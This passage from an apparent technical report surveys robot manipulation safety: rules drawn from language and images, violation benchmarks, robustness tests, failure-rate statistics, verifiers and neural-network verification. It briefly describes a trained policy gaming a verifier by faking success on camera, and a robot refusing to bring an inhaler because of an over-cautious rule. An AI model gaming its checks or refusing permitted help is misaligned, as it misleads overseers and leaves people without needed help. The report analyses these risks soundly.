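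The second case depends on an earlier event. The robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, and another request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera cannot show whether any paint remains, and the task record is marked "cleaned". A robot that relies on the record may smear paint on the chair. The same mistake could make someone ill if the cloth had been used on raw chicken instead of paint.

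Temporal logic can easily express the rule that a dirty cloth must not touch a clean surface until it has been washed, and *SafeManip* includes a template much like it. The hard part is knowing when the cloth is clean. Huang and colleagues' monitor gets that fact from the simulator, but a real robot would have to work it out. Safety Chip, an earlier system, uses temporal logic to track rules while a robot acts and rejects high-level actions that would break them. However, Tsai and colleagues point out that it assumes its information about the world is correct, so it would not catch the error if a dirty cloth were recorded as clean.

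They propose attaching each restriction to a particular object and keeping it in force until there is evidence about that same object, such as a fresh inspection or the user's confirmation. This would make the robot slower and more likely to ask questions, which seems reasonable for raw chicken but perhaps irritating for paint. They also discuss a robot that notices danger too late to recover safely, which is a problem for its runtime safety controls.

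### Drawing rules from language and images

If engineers cannot list every hazard in advance, the robot might get some of its rules from the people and objects around it. Most directly, a user can state a rule. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts requests such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". An object detector draws a box around the area in the camera image. The robot projects the box onto its map of the floor, adds it to the places it must not enter, and updates the controller that keeps it out.

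This works for rules that only the user could know. An expensive rug looks like ordinary floor to a robot that maps shapes, but its owner may not want wheels on it. However, the method depends on somebody noticing the hazard and mentioning it in time, which a toddler or a visitor may not do.

Another approach is to collect rules in advance from many imagined situations. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a collection a robot constitution. A model receives these rules, written in ordinary language, along with each question about what the robot should do. The researchers also released the first version of ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions.

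The rules and test questions in one robot safety benchmark were produced together. Given a photograph of a real home or office, one model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it to the picture. The first model then wrote instructions with good and bad consequences, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. Another part of the benchmark draws on 338,265 injury cases that US hospitals recorded in 2023. The full benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people supplied only 1,140 of the labels.

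The first draft of a rule often fails in unusual cases. Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. Sermanet and colleagues had a model invent such cases and amend the rules to handle them. Here, the amended rule asked the robot to minimise harm. Amending one generated constitution, or set of rules, raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions or using no constitution.

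Even at that rate, the model disagreed with people on roughly one question in six. ASIMOV also tests how a model judges a proposed instruction, not the movements that follow. A model could reject "put the soft toy on the hot stove" every time and still approve "move the lamp", because the instruction doesn't mention the cord.

A semantic safety filter turns the meaning of a scene into limits on how the robot moves. Tsai and colleagues describe one that made a robot arm move differently when carrying a cup of water than when carrying a dry sponge. In a kitchen, it also kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

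*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that infers a mobile robot's safety rules from camera images as the robot travels. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, labels regions as safe or unsafe using four spatial terms ("on", "near", "around" and "between"). If the camera shows a wet-floor sign, for instance, the model should label the area around the sign as unsafe. A second model finds the sign in the image, and depth measurements place it on a grid of 20-centimetre floor cells. A filter then changes the robot's planned motion as little as possible while keeping the robot within the safe cells.

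Ravichandran and colleagues ran CORE 60 times in simulated warehouses, hospitals and residential areas. In half of the runs, the planned route was unsafe, such as one leading past a line of traffic cones. CORE handled 28 of those 30 correctly. A version with rules that a language model had written before seeing the place handled 5, and ordinary obstacle avoidance handled none. When the researchers gave the system the correct rules for each place in advance, it handled 29. So a fixed list of rules can work well if its author knows the place, but a company that sells robots to 100,000 homes will not know each home.

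They then ran 30 trials with a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, repeating each of six tasks five times. CORE succeeded in 26. In one failure, the model imposed an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. The others came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. None came from the filter, which enforced every correct boundary it received.

These results suggest that enforcing constraints is easier than recognising hazards, at least for a robot that only has to stay out of certain areas. Recognition was less reliable and slower. On 100 test images, the vision-language model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time and took 4.1 seconds per image. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about two metres in that time. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, but this figure depends on their estimate of how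 often the model detects hazards. CORE's four spatial terms also cannot express that moving a lamp will pull a pitcher.

Part of CORE's funding came from SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme covers robots that carry out spoken or written requests in places their designers have not seen. DARPA considers current assurance methods inadequate for these robots because their models can produce false facts and overconfident reasoning, and can be manipulated through prompts. Applications closed in January 2025, and the work is still under way.

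### How often policies break the rules

Robot benchmarks usually judge success by where the objects end up. A policy can therefore get full marks for putting a plate in the cupboard even if it scraped the plate along the wall on the way. Several groups have added written rules to simulated household tasks to measure how often policies complete a task while breaking a rule.

Huang and colleagues monitored seven policies on two existing benchmarks, RoboCasa365 (simulated kitchen work) and LIBERO (simpler tabletop tasks). Depending on the policy, 29–42% of kitchen runs and 3–27% of tabletop runs broke at least one rule. Failed runs had more violations per opportunity, meaning an event such as a grasp or a release that makes a rule apply. But successful runs still had between 0.007 and 0.041 violations per opportunity. At a rate of 0.02, a task with twenty opportunities would average 0.4 violations.

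More capable policies are not reliably safer. On the tabletop tasks, policies that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules per opportunity. In the kitchen they tended to break more, but this trend was based on only five policies and was not statistically significant.

Other groups wrote different rules and counted different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 tasks designed to separate safety from success. *SafeStage* (2026) evaluates four policies and covers hazards before, during and after a task.

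| Source | Runs counted | Share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, kitchen | All runs | 29–42% |
| Huang and colleagues, tabletop | All runs | 3–27% |
| Fan and colleagues, tabletop, policies above 90% success | All runs | 18–28% |
| Fan and colleagues, kitchen | Successful runs | 38–56% |
| Peng and colleagues | Successful runs | 6–21% |
| *SafeStage* | All runs, counting only violations in runs that succeeded | 23.9% |

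A policy can also look safe because it does very little. Peng and colleagues found that policies without extra training for their tasks appeared 78–83% safe. But those policies broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs in which they engaged with the task at all.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, ran into the same difficulty when they rescored the top two policies from a 2025 household-robot competition. One task was to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. Under the competition's scoring, a robot that stored all three but left the door open earned 0.75. The new scoring gave no credit for an appliance that the robot had dropped on the way, which lowered the score to 0.50.

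Over 20 tasks, this change lowered the winner's average only from 0.256 to 0.239. The drop was small partly because the policy often failed before earning any credit that could be deducted. A direct count of violations is more informative. The winner mishandled the objects it was supposed to move in 17 of the 20 tasks, and the runner-up did so in 16.

Rasouli and colleagues also tried awarding points for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that the robot left undisturbed. The winner's average rose to 0.356, because even a robot that does nothing earns those points. When asked to cook cabbage, the winner achieved none of its goals and averaged 1.5 violations involving supporting objects per attempt, but still scored 0.389. Reporting success and violations separately is better than combining them in one score.

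The percentages also depend on whether the rules are sensible. Fan and colleagues found that every successful run by every policy broke a rule in one kitchen task, which involved moving an object from a drawer to a counter. The policies may all make avoidable contact, or the task may be impossible without contact that the rule forbids. Nearly all of these results come from simulators, which can calculate contact forces inaccurately, but a small trial with a real arm also found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs.

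Adding rules to the instruction helped little. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues gave a policy a long list of safety rules along with its task. Its violation rate fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but its success rate also fell, from 43.9% to 6.9%. They treat the result as exploratory, since a policy may handle any unfamiliar prompt badly. Training on the rules has worked better. Fan and colleagues trained one policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, which raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8% with little loss of success.

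### Rules written by people and by models

An assessor can read a rule written by a person, such as "speed at or below 0.25 metres per second within 1 metre of a person", dispute its numbers, and hold the manufacturer to them. Wan and colleagues reviewed roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and concluded that formal rules can give strong guarantees, as long as the rules, measurements and assumptions about physics match the task. Conditions in a home can easily break that match, as in the examples of the lamp and the cloth.

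Models can generate rules for many more situations, and the ASIMOV results suggest that those rules can be better than human ones. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the human-written constitutions included Asimov's three laws, which he devised for short stories, and the generated rules came from the same process as some of the test questions. However, the generated rules also improved results on the hospital injury cases, which were not used to produce them. A comparison with rules from experienced safety engineers who had seen the same images would be more informative. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before anyone uses it.

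It is probably better to divide the work between people and models. People would decide which outcomes to prevent, such as a child getting hold of a knife, and set numerical limits where they can. Models would work out what those decisions mean in a particular room. Huang and colleagues built their catalogue of object properties in a similar way, combining simulator data and fixed common-sense rules with language-model suggestions that they then checked.

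The division also needs a rule about who can lift a restriction. Tsai and colleagues argue that an observation may trigger or refine a protection but should not be able to rewrite it. If a homeowner has closed a room to the robot, a guest's request to fetch something from that room should not reopen it. Most current VLAs cannot reliably make this distinction because the rule and the request both reach them as text, with nothing marking which has priority.

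Letting models add restrictions freely can also be harmful. CORE's overly cautious rule only stopped a robot from crossing a laboratory, but a household robot that wrongly classed an inhaler as a forbidden medicine could refuse to bring it to someone having an asthma attack. Someone in the house therefore needs the authority to overrule the robot quickly, and the manufacturer has to decide whether the guest should have that authority.

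## Testing a policy for robustness

Robustness is how well a policy keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training. A policy that follows every rule in the developer's test kitchen may break one in a home with dimmer light or a higher table. Developers measure robustness by varying such conditions and counting failures. They can then estimate a failure rate, but only for conditions like the ones they tested. Showing that serious accidents are rare takes far more trials than a laboratory can run.

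### How a test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the kitchen robot can still carry a glass to the sink when conditions change. The developer first measures how often the robot succeeds under normal conditions, then changes one factor at a time, perhaps the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the position of the glass, the wording of the request or the arm's starting pose. Because the other factors stay fixed, any drop in success has one likely cause.

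*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a small test of this kind on OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA. In simulation, the policy completed 57 of 100 runs with normal camera images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle hid part of each image. Both sets of runs began from the same simulated states, so the rectangle most likely caused the drop.

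*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same design on a much larger scale. It applied 22 kinds of change to the 40 tasks of the tabletop benchmark LIBERO, each at three strengths and with five random seeds per strength. That makes 13,200 altered runs per policy, plus 200 normal ones for comparison. The success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, fell from 97.0% in the normal runs to 62.7% in the altered ones.

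Testing a disturbance at several strengths can reveal differences between policies that a single strength would hide. OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its normal success with mild motion blur, 29% with medium blur, and 2% with strong blur. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths.

Factors can also do more damage together than their separate effects predict. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of normal runs, 59.7% with the camera moved and 77.1% with the objects rearranged. If the two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be 0.597 × 0.771 / 0.971, or about 47%. *LIBERO-Plus* tested pairs of changes 2,000 times each, and success rates were consistently lower than independence predicts.

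Five factors with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and running 20 three-minute trials of each would take 1,024 hours. The developer could instead test 16 combinations in which every pair of settings from different factors appears once, which would take 16 hours. These tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

A failure counts against the policy only if the altered task is still possible. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) therefore moved objects to new positions and kept only the positions where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time.

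The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness is evidence of safety only when it is tied to a specific hazard. A robot that cannot find the glass in dim light, for example, has failed its task but harmed nobody. Most of the benchmarks below record only whether the policy finished its task, so their scores are at best indirect evidence about safety.

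### Near-perfect scores and small changes

By 2025, many policies were succeeding in more than 95% of LIBERO's tests, but those tests differ very little from the training demonstrations. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten tasks in one part of the benchmark, the target object always starts within 0.7 millimetres of its position in the demonstrations.

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on altered versions of the tasks. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three of them.

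| Policy | Normal | Camera moved | New starting pose | Reworded request | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 (predecessor of π0.5) | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

Moving the main camera or changing the arm's starting pose usually reduced performance the most. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped, probably because its close-up view of the object changes little when the main camera moves or the room gets darker.

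OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded requests well, but further tests suggest that it largely ignored them. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the policy tended to fetch the original one. A test that only rewords requests would have scored this policy as robust to language.

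Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. Policies reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. Some policies that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% when the researchers moved objects or changed the task. With moved objects, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time in any group of tasks.

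### Whether scores have recovered

Scores have largely recovered on LIBERO-Plus but not on LIBERO-PRO. In October 2025, the best policy without extra training on altered scenes scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 89.6% for a policy released in July 2026, and *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.6% in November.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO | Source |
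|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | – | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | – | Fei and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 84.4% | 58.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 94.6% | 63.2% | Liang and colleagues |

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes how a scene looks, so the motion from the demonstrations often still works. LIBERO-PRO also moves objects and includes new tasks, and both changes require a different motion. An average over all LIBERO-PRO tests can hide how badly a policy does on these two. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), for example, scored 93% with reworded requests and 72% with restyled objects, but 18% with moved objects and 21% with new tasks.

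A general reasoning model does better on the hard half. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error in simulation to train a model that reasons in words before each movement. When the request named a new task in a familiar scene, this model succeeded in 57.4% of runs, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. It was weaker on ordinary LIBERO tasks, at 74.4%, and slow, with about 4.3 seconds of reasoning before each move even on a very fast chip. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), adding a trained planning model to a VLA also raised success on moved objects and new tasks, from 50.0% to 71.0%.

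Policies still do much worse on benchmarks that introduce new kinds of change. Chen and colleagues tested seven policies, and every success rate fell by at least 34 percentage points, from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 17 policies and includes changes in the middle of a run, such as an object that moves while the arm is reaching for it. These changes lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Neither benchmark included CogACT2, so the best current policies may lose less.

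Flaws in the benchmarks may distort some of these scores. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, all five policies tested scored 9–13% on three combinations of changes, although they scored 70–99% on each change alone. Succeeding at only one of the benchmark's eight test tasks would give 12.5%, so the combinations may have made the other seven impossible. Ide and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus adds stray text, such as camera settings, to 85% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the scores of two small policies by as much as 52 points, though the scores of the other eight changed by no more than about 8 points.

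Results also depend on settings that are easy to overlook, such as how many of its predicted actions a VLA carries out before it processes a new camera image. With objects moved by 4 to 12 centimetres, π0.5 succeeded 40.2% of the time when it carried out 50 actions between images, and 89.5% when it carried out 10. A developer who reports a robustness score therefore needs to report this setting and use the same one in the product.

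### What failure-free trials prove

Even a policy that never fails in testing has some unknown failure rate, and statistics can put an upper bound on it. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Fifty trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 6%, and 300 give about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be less than 5%.

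The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that its robot causes at most one dangerous event per million hours, the highest failure rate that PL d allows for a stop circuit, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without such an event. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 3,000 hours each, or just over two years at four hours a day. If one event occurs in that time, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the fleet needs 4.7 million hours in total, with no further events. The same calculation applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours.

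Few manufacturers could collect this evidence before selling a robot, and collecting it afterwards exposes customers to the risk. Testing can still rule out high failure rates with a practical number of trials. If dropping a glass once in a hundred attempts is acceptable, 300 trials without a drop are enough. For rare and serious harms, the manufacturer needs more than testing, such as a limit on the arm's force or a proof about part of the system.

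### When the 3/n rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Repeating the same conditions can violate this assumption, but running the same policy on every robot does not, because that policy is what the developer is testing. Suppose a developer runs 30 trials in each of 100 kitchens and sees no failures. For 3,000 independent trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if success depends entirely on the kitchen, for example on whether its worktop is reflective, then the other 29 trials in each kitchen add no information. The developer effectively has 100 trials and an upper bound of 3%.

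The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on individual LIBERO tasks. On one task, its score on the standard test stayed at 100%, but its success rate with the object in other positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A manufacturer that repeated only the standard test after a monthly update would have approved this update. Success in other positions fell for all 21 combinations of task and training method they tried.

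Finally, the test conditions have to match the conditions of use. X-VLA and π0.5 both scored about 98% on a group of standard LIBERO tasks, but when the objects were moved, X-VLA scored 22.1% and π0.5 scored 89.5%. More runs of the standard test would have measured the two 98% scores more precisely without revealing this difference. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 8,027 successes in 10,030 runs for a policy on LIBERO-Plus. The statistical uncertainty is less than one percentage point, but that figure applies only to the benchmark's mixture of changes, which was not designed to match the mixture in real homes.

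The count can also be too low because nobody noticed an event. If the robot leaves a knife within a toddler's reach and the toddler never touches it, the household will probably not report it. Automatic monitors can count such lapses, and because lapses are much more common than injuries, a manufacturer can estimate their rate from far fewer hours of operation. It still has to work out how often a lapse leads to an injury.

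### Blind and sequential trials on real robots

Trials on real robots are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time, so most studies run few of them. In *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026), a new version of π0.5 succeeded in 49 of 80 trials and the original in 34 of 80. The difference is 19 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 34. Reliably distinguishing a policy with a 95% success rate from one with a 90% success rate would take roughly 430 trials of each.

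With so few trials, small biases can affect the result. An operator who hopes the new policy will win may place the cup a little more conveniently for it, or give it longer before declaring a failure. Blind trials prevent this by hiding from the operator which policy is in control. Toyota Research Institute used blind trials in random order for its 2025 study of "large behavior models", policies trained on many tasks. The study included about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

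RoboArena, also from 2025, spreads the evaluation work across seven academic institutions. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and says which did better. Wan and colleagues describe it as a direct use of human judgement, because the final ranking comes from these preferences. A common way to build such a ranking is to give each policy a strength and assume that a policy of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). A policy of strength 3 should then beat one of strength 1 three times out of four.

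RoboArena's evaluators choose their own scenes, so a developer cannot easily train a policy for the test. But a ranking does not show how often a policy fails, so the top-ranked policy may still break a glass every day.

Researchers would also like to stop a comparison as soon as the answer is clear. Repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate, because each check is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. With five evenly spaced checks, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 14%. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Toyota researchers and colleagues at Princeton University have developed one for comparing robot policies. It saves the most trials when one policy is clearly better, and few or none when the two are close.

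### Simulators and learned world models

A conventional simulator uses equations written by engineers to calculate how objects move. It can run thousands of trials overnight, repeat a scene exactly and simulate breakages without damaging real objects. It also tracks every object's position, so scoring is automatic. Its weakness is that its physics differs from the real world's, especially for contact, friction and soft objects.

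Tang and colleagues' results give some idea of how well simulated scores carry over to a real robot. They compared three versions of their model on two tasks, picking up an object and aligning blocks, first in simulation and then on a physical two-armed robot that none of the versions had trained on.

| Version | Simulated pick-up | Simulated alignment | Real trials, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
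| Before robot training | 10.7% | 13.0% | 0 of 30 |
| After training on LIBERO | 39.9% | 17.0% | 7 of 30 |
| After further training on these two tasks | 71.2% | 78.8% | 18 of 30 |

The simulator ranked the versions correctly but overstated how well each one performed on the real robot. The robots were different models, which may explain part of the difference. There were also few real trials, and 18 successes in 30 is consistent with a true success rate from 42% to 75%.

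A learned world model replaces the equations of a physics simulator with a neural network trained on video. Given a camera image and the robot's next actions, it generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to them as if they were real. A developer can therefore test the policy in a new scene by editing a photograph, without modeling every object in it.

Google DeepMind built a test of this kind on its video generator, Veo. The test, described by Wan and colleagues, runs policies in ordinary scenes, unfamiliar scenes and scenes designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and a person judges each generated video. Google DeepMind compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, and Veo was good at predicting which versions would do better.

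For safety, though, the failure rate matters as much as the ranking. If a world model missed half of every policy's failures, it would still rank the policies correctly, but each would appear to fail half as often as it does. Wan and colleagues use the term "outcome preservation" to mean that a generated run succeeds or fails as the real one would have. World models are likely to be worst at this for accidents, because their training data contains few videos of robots breaking glass or cutting someone. Using them to compare policies and find scenes worth testing on a real robot seems sensible, but a failure rate measured entirely in generated video should carry little weight in an assurance case.

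### Searching for failures

Random testing is inefficient because most trials use scenes that the policy handles well. A search for failures uses the result of each trial to choose the next. For example, to test the rule that the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person's face, the program runs a few scenes and calculates the satisfaction margin for each. It then makes small changes to the scene with the lowest margin, such as moving the person or dimming the light, and runs the new versions. Repeating this tends to lower the margin until the robot breaks the rule.

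This works best when the margin changes gradually. It gives little guidance when the failure is sudden, as when the policy mistakes a pill for a sweet. People can then suggest scenes that seem likely to confuse the robot, and a language model can produce many more. Either way, someone should check that the scenes are realistic. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reviewed every altered task six times and corrected or removed the invalid ones.

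A search produces examples to fix, but it does not directly give a failure rate because it targets unusually difficult scenes. If 20 of 1,000 searched scenes end in failure, the rate in homes is probably much lower than 2%. A developer can correct for this if they know how much more common each kind of scene is in the search than in homes. If all 20 failures came from a kind of scene that was 100 times more common in the search, each counts as a hundredth of a failure, and the estimated rate is 0.02%. In practice, nobody has good figures for how often such scenes occur in homes, such as a toddler standing behind an open dishwasher door.

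Training a policy on a failure found in testing can fix that failure but leave others largely unsolved. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, training π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks raised its success rate with obstacles in its path from 19.8% to 96.3%, even on tasks left out of that training. The same training raised its success rate with a moved camera only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of change out of training altogether, so that the final test can still reveal weaknesses that training hasn't fixed.

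### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Every method in this section needs a way to judge whether a run was good. Wan and colleagues' survey, *No Free Checker*, calls this a verifier and compares about 150 of them on two properties. Availability is high when a verdict takes few resources, comes early in a run and can be repeated often. Credibility is how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did its task well. Across the four groups in the table, the survey found that credibility falls as availability rises.

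| Source of the verdict | Availability | Why a high score may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person watching the run | Low: slow and expensive | People can be inconsistent |
| A written rule | High once the positions of objects are known | The rule or the measurements may not fit the task |
| A trained model that judges images or video | High, with frequent scores during a run | The model may misjudge unfamiliar scenes |
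| The policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Highest, with almost no extra cost | The signals describe the policy, not what happened |

In the kitchen example, a person who inspects the pill box afterwards can say with confidence whether each pill is in the right compartment, but the inspection takes time and comes too late to stop a mistake. The policy's own confidence is available before the gripper opens, but the policy may be completely confident even when it has mistaken one pill for another.

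Wan and colleagues found this pattern in published work and did not measure all 150 verifiers on a common scale. There are also partial exceptions, such as a simulator's check that the plate is in the cupboard. This check takes little computation, gives an immediate result and is almost always right about the simulated plate. It is less credible when the developer uses it to predict what a real robot will do.

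Developers can make the trade-off less severe by having people check the cheap verifier. If a model judges 10,000 videos and people judge a random 300 of them, the developer can estimate how often the model calls a failure a success. But the sample has to include enough real failures. With a 2% failure rate, 300 videos would contain only about six, so the developer should also have people review extra videos from difficult scenes.

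A verifier that agrees with people on recorded runs may stop agreeing with them once developers use it to train a policy. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the policy can learn behaviour that the verifier wrongly scores as success, such as holding a cup where it only looks on camera as if it is on the shelf. Wan and colleagues therefore also consider how accurate a verifier remains when something is actively searching for its mistakes. A manufacturer that trains its policy against one verifier should use a different verifier, or people, to decide whether the policy is ready for release.

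## Proving properties of a neural network policy

Formal verification can rule out failures that testing misses if the network is small enough and the developer can describe the inputs and the requirement mathematically. Researchers now routinely prove properties of networks with a few inputs, but they cannot yet do so for a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Faster software would help with the model's size, but developers would still need a mathematical description of the inputs and the requirement.

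### The question a proof answers

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier must determine whether any input in the set leads to a forbidden output. Any such input is a counterexample, and the developer can run the network on it to see the failure. If there are none, the property holds for every input in the set.

Suppose a small network sets the kitchen robot's speed, in metres per second, from its distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

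speed = ReLU(2d − 1) − ReLU(d − 1)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In this example, a robot stands still within half a metre of a person and reaches 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre. The developer wants to prove that the robot's speed is at most 1.3 metres per second whenever the person is between 0.4 and 1.2 metres away.

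The developer passes the whole range of distances through the network at once, because trying them one by one would never finish. If d is between 0.4 and 1.2, then 2d − 1 is between −0.2 and 1.4, and its ReLU is between 0 and 1.4. d − 1 is between −0.6 and 0.2, and its ReLU is between 0 and 0.2. The speed is therefore at most 1.4 − 0 = 1.4. This bound is too weak to prove the limit of 1.3.

The true maximum is 1.2, at a distance of 1.2 metres. The calculation overestimates it by combining two values that never occur at the same distance. The first term is largest at d = 1.2, but the second term is zero only when d is at most 1. Such a bound is never too low, so it cannot certify an unsafe network, but it can fail to certify a safe one.

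### Branch and bound

The developer can tighten the bound by splitting the range and repeating the calculation on each piece, first at 1.0 and then at 1.1.

| Distance (m) | First term | Second term | Highest possible speed | "At most 1.3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Proved |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 1.4 | Unproved, so split again |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 1.2 | Proved |
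| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.3 | Proved |

The three proved pieces cover every distance from 0.4 to 1.2, so the property holds. This method, called branch and bound, continues until every piece passes, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

A stricter limit needs smaller pieces. Proving "at most 1.21" would require a piece no wider than 1 centimetre next to d = 1.2. The number of inputs affects the number of pieces far more. Cutting one input's range into ten gives ten pieces, but doing the same for five inputs gives 100,000. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each input's range in half would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

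For larger networks, tools therefore often split on the neurons instead. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once a tool has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula. In the example, both ReLUs are on beyond 1 metre, so the speed is (2d − 1) − (d − 1) = d, and the tool finds the exact maximum of 1.2 without splitting the range further.

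Every undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them allow about a million billion combinations. Good bounds let a tool rule out most of these without checking them individually. The problem is still NP-complete, as Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What current tools can prove

The best public evidence on neural network verification tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs them on rented computers of equal cost. Each case has a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

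*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from 275 parameters to 138 million. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines branch and bound with bounds that record how each neuron depends on the input, which reduces the kind of overestimate in the speed example.

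In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%) in the main track, but almost a third of the track's cases came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which two tools solved completely. α,β-CROWN's results on other benchmarks varied widely.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
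| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network here, but some of its cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet the best tool left 77 cases unsolved within the 100-second limit for each. Transformers, the type of network behind most VLAs, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark also excludes the easiest cases, so the tool would do better on a random selection. However, its transformers were cut down to two or three layers and classify only about 60% of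 images correctly.

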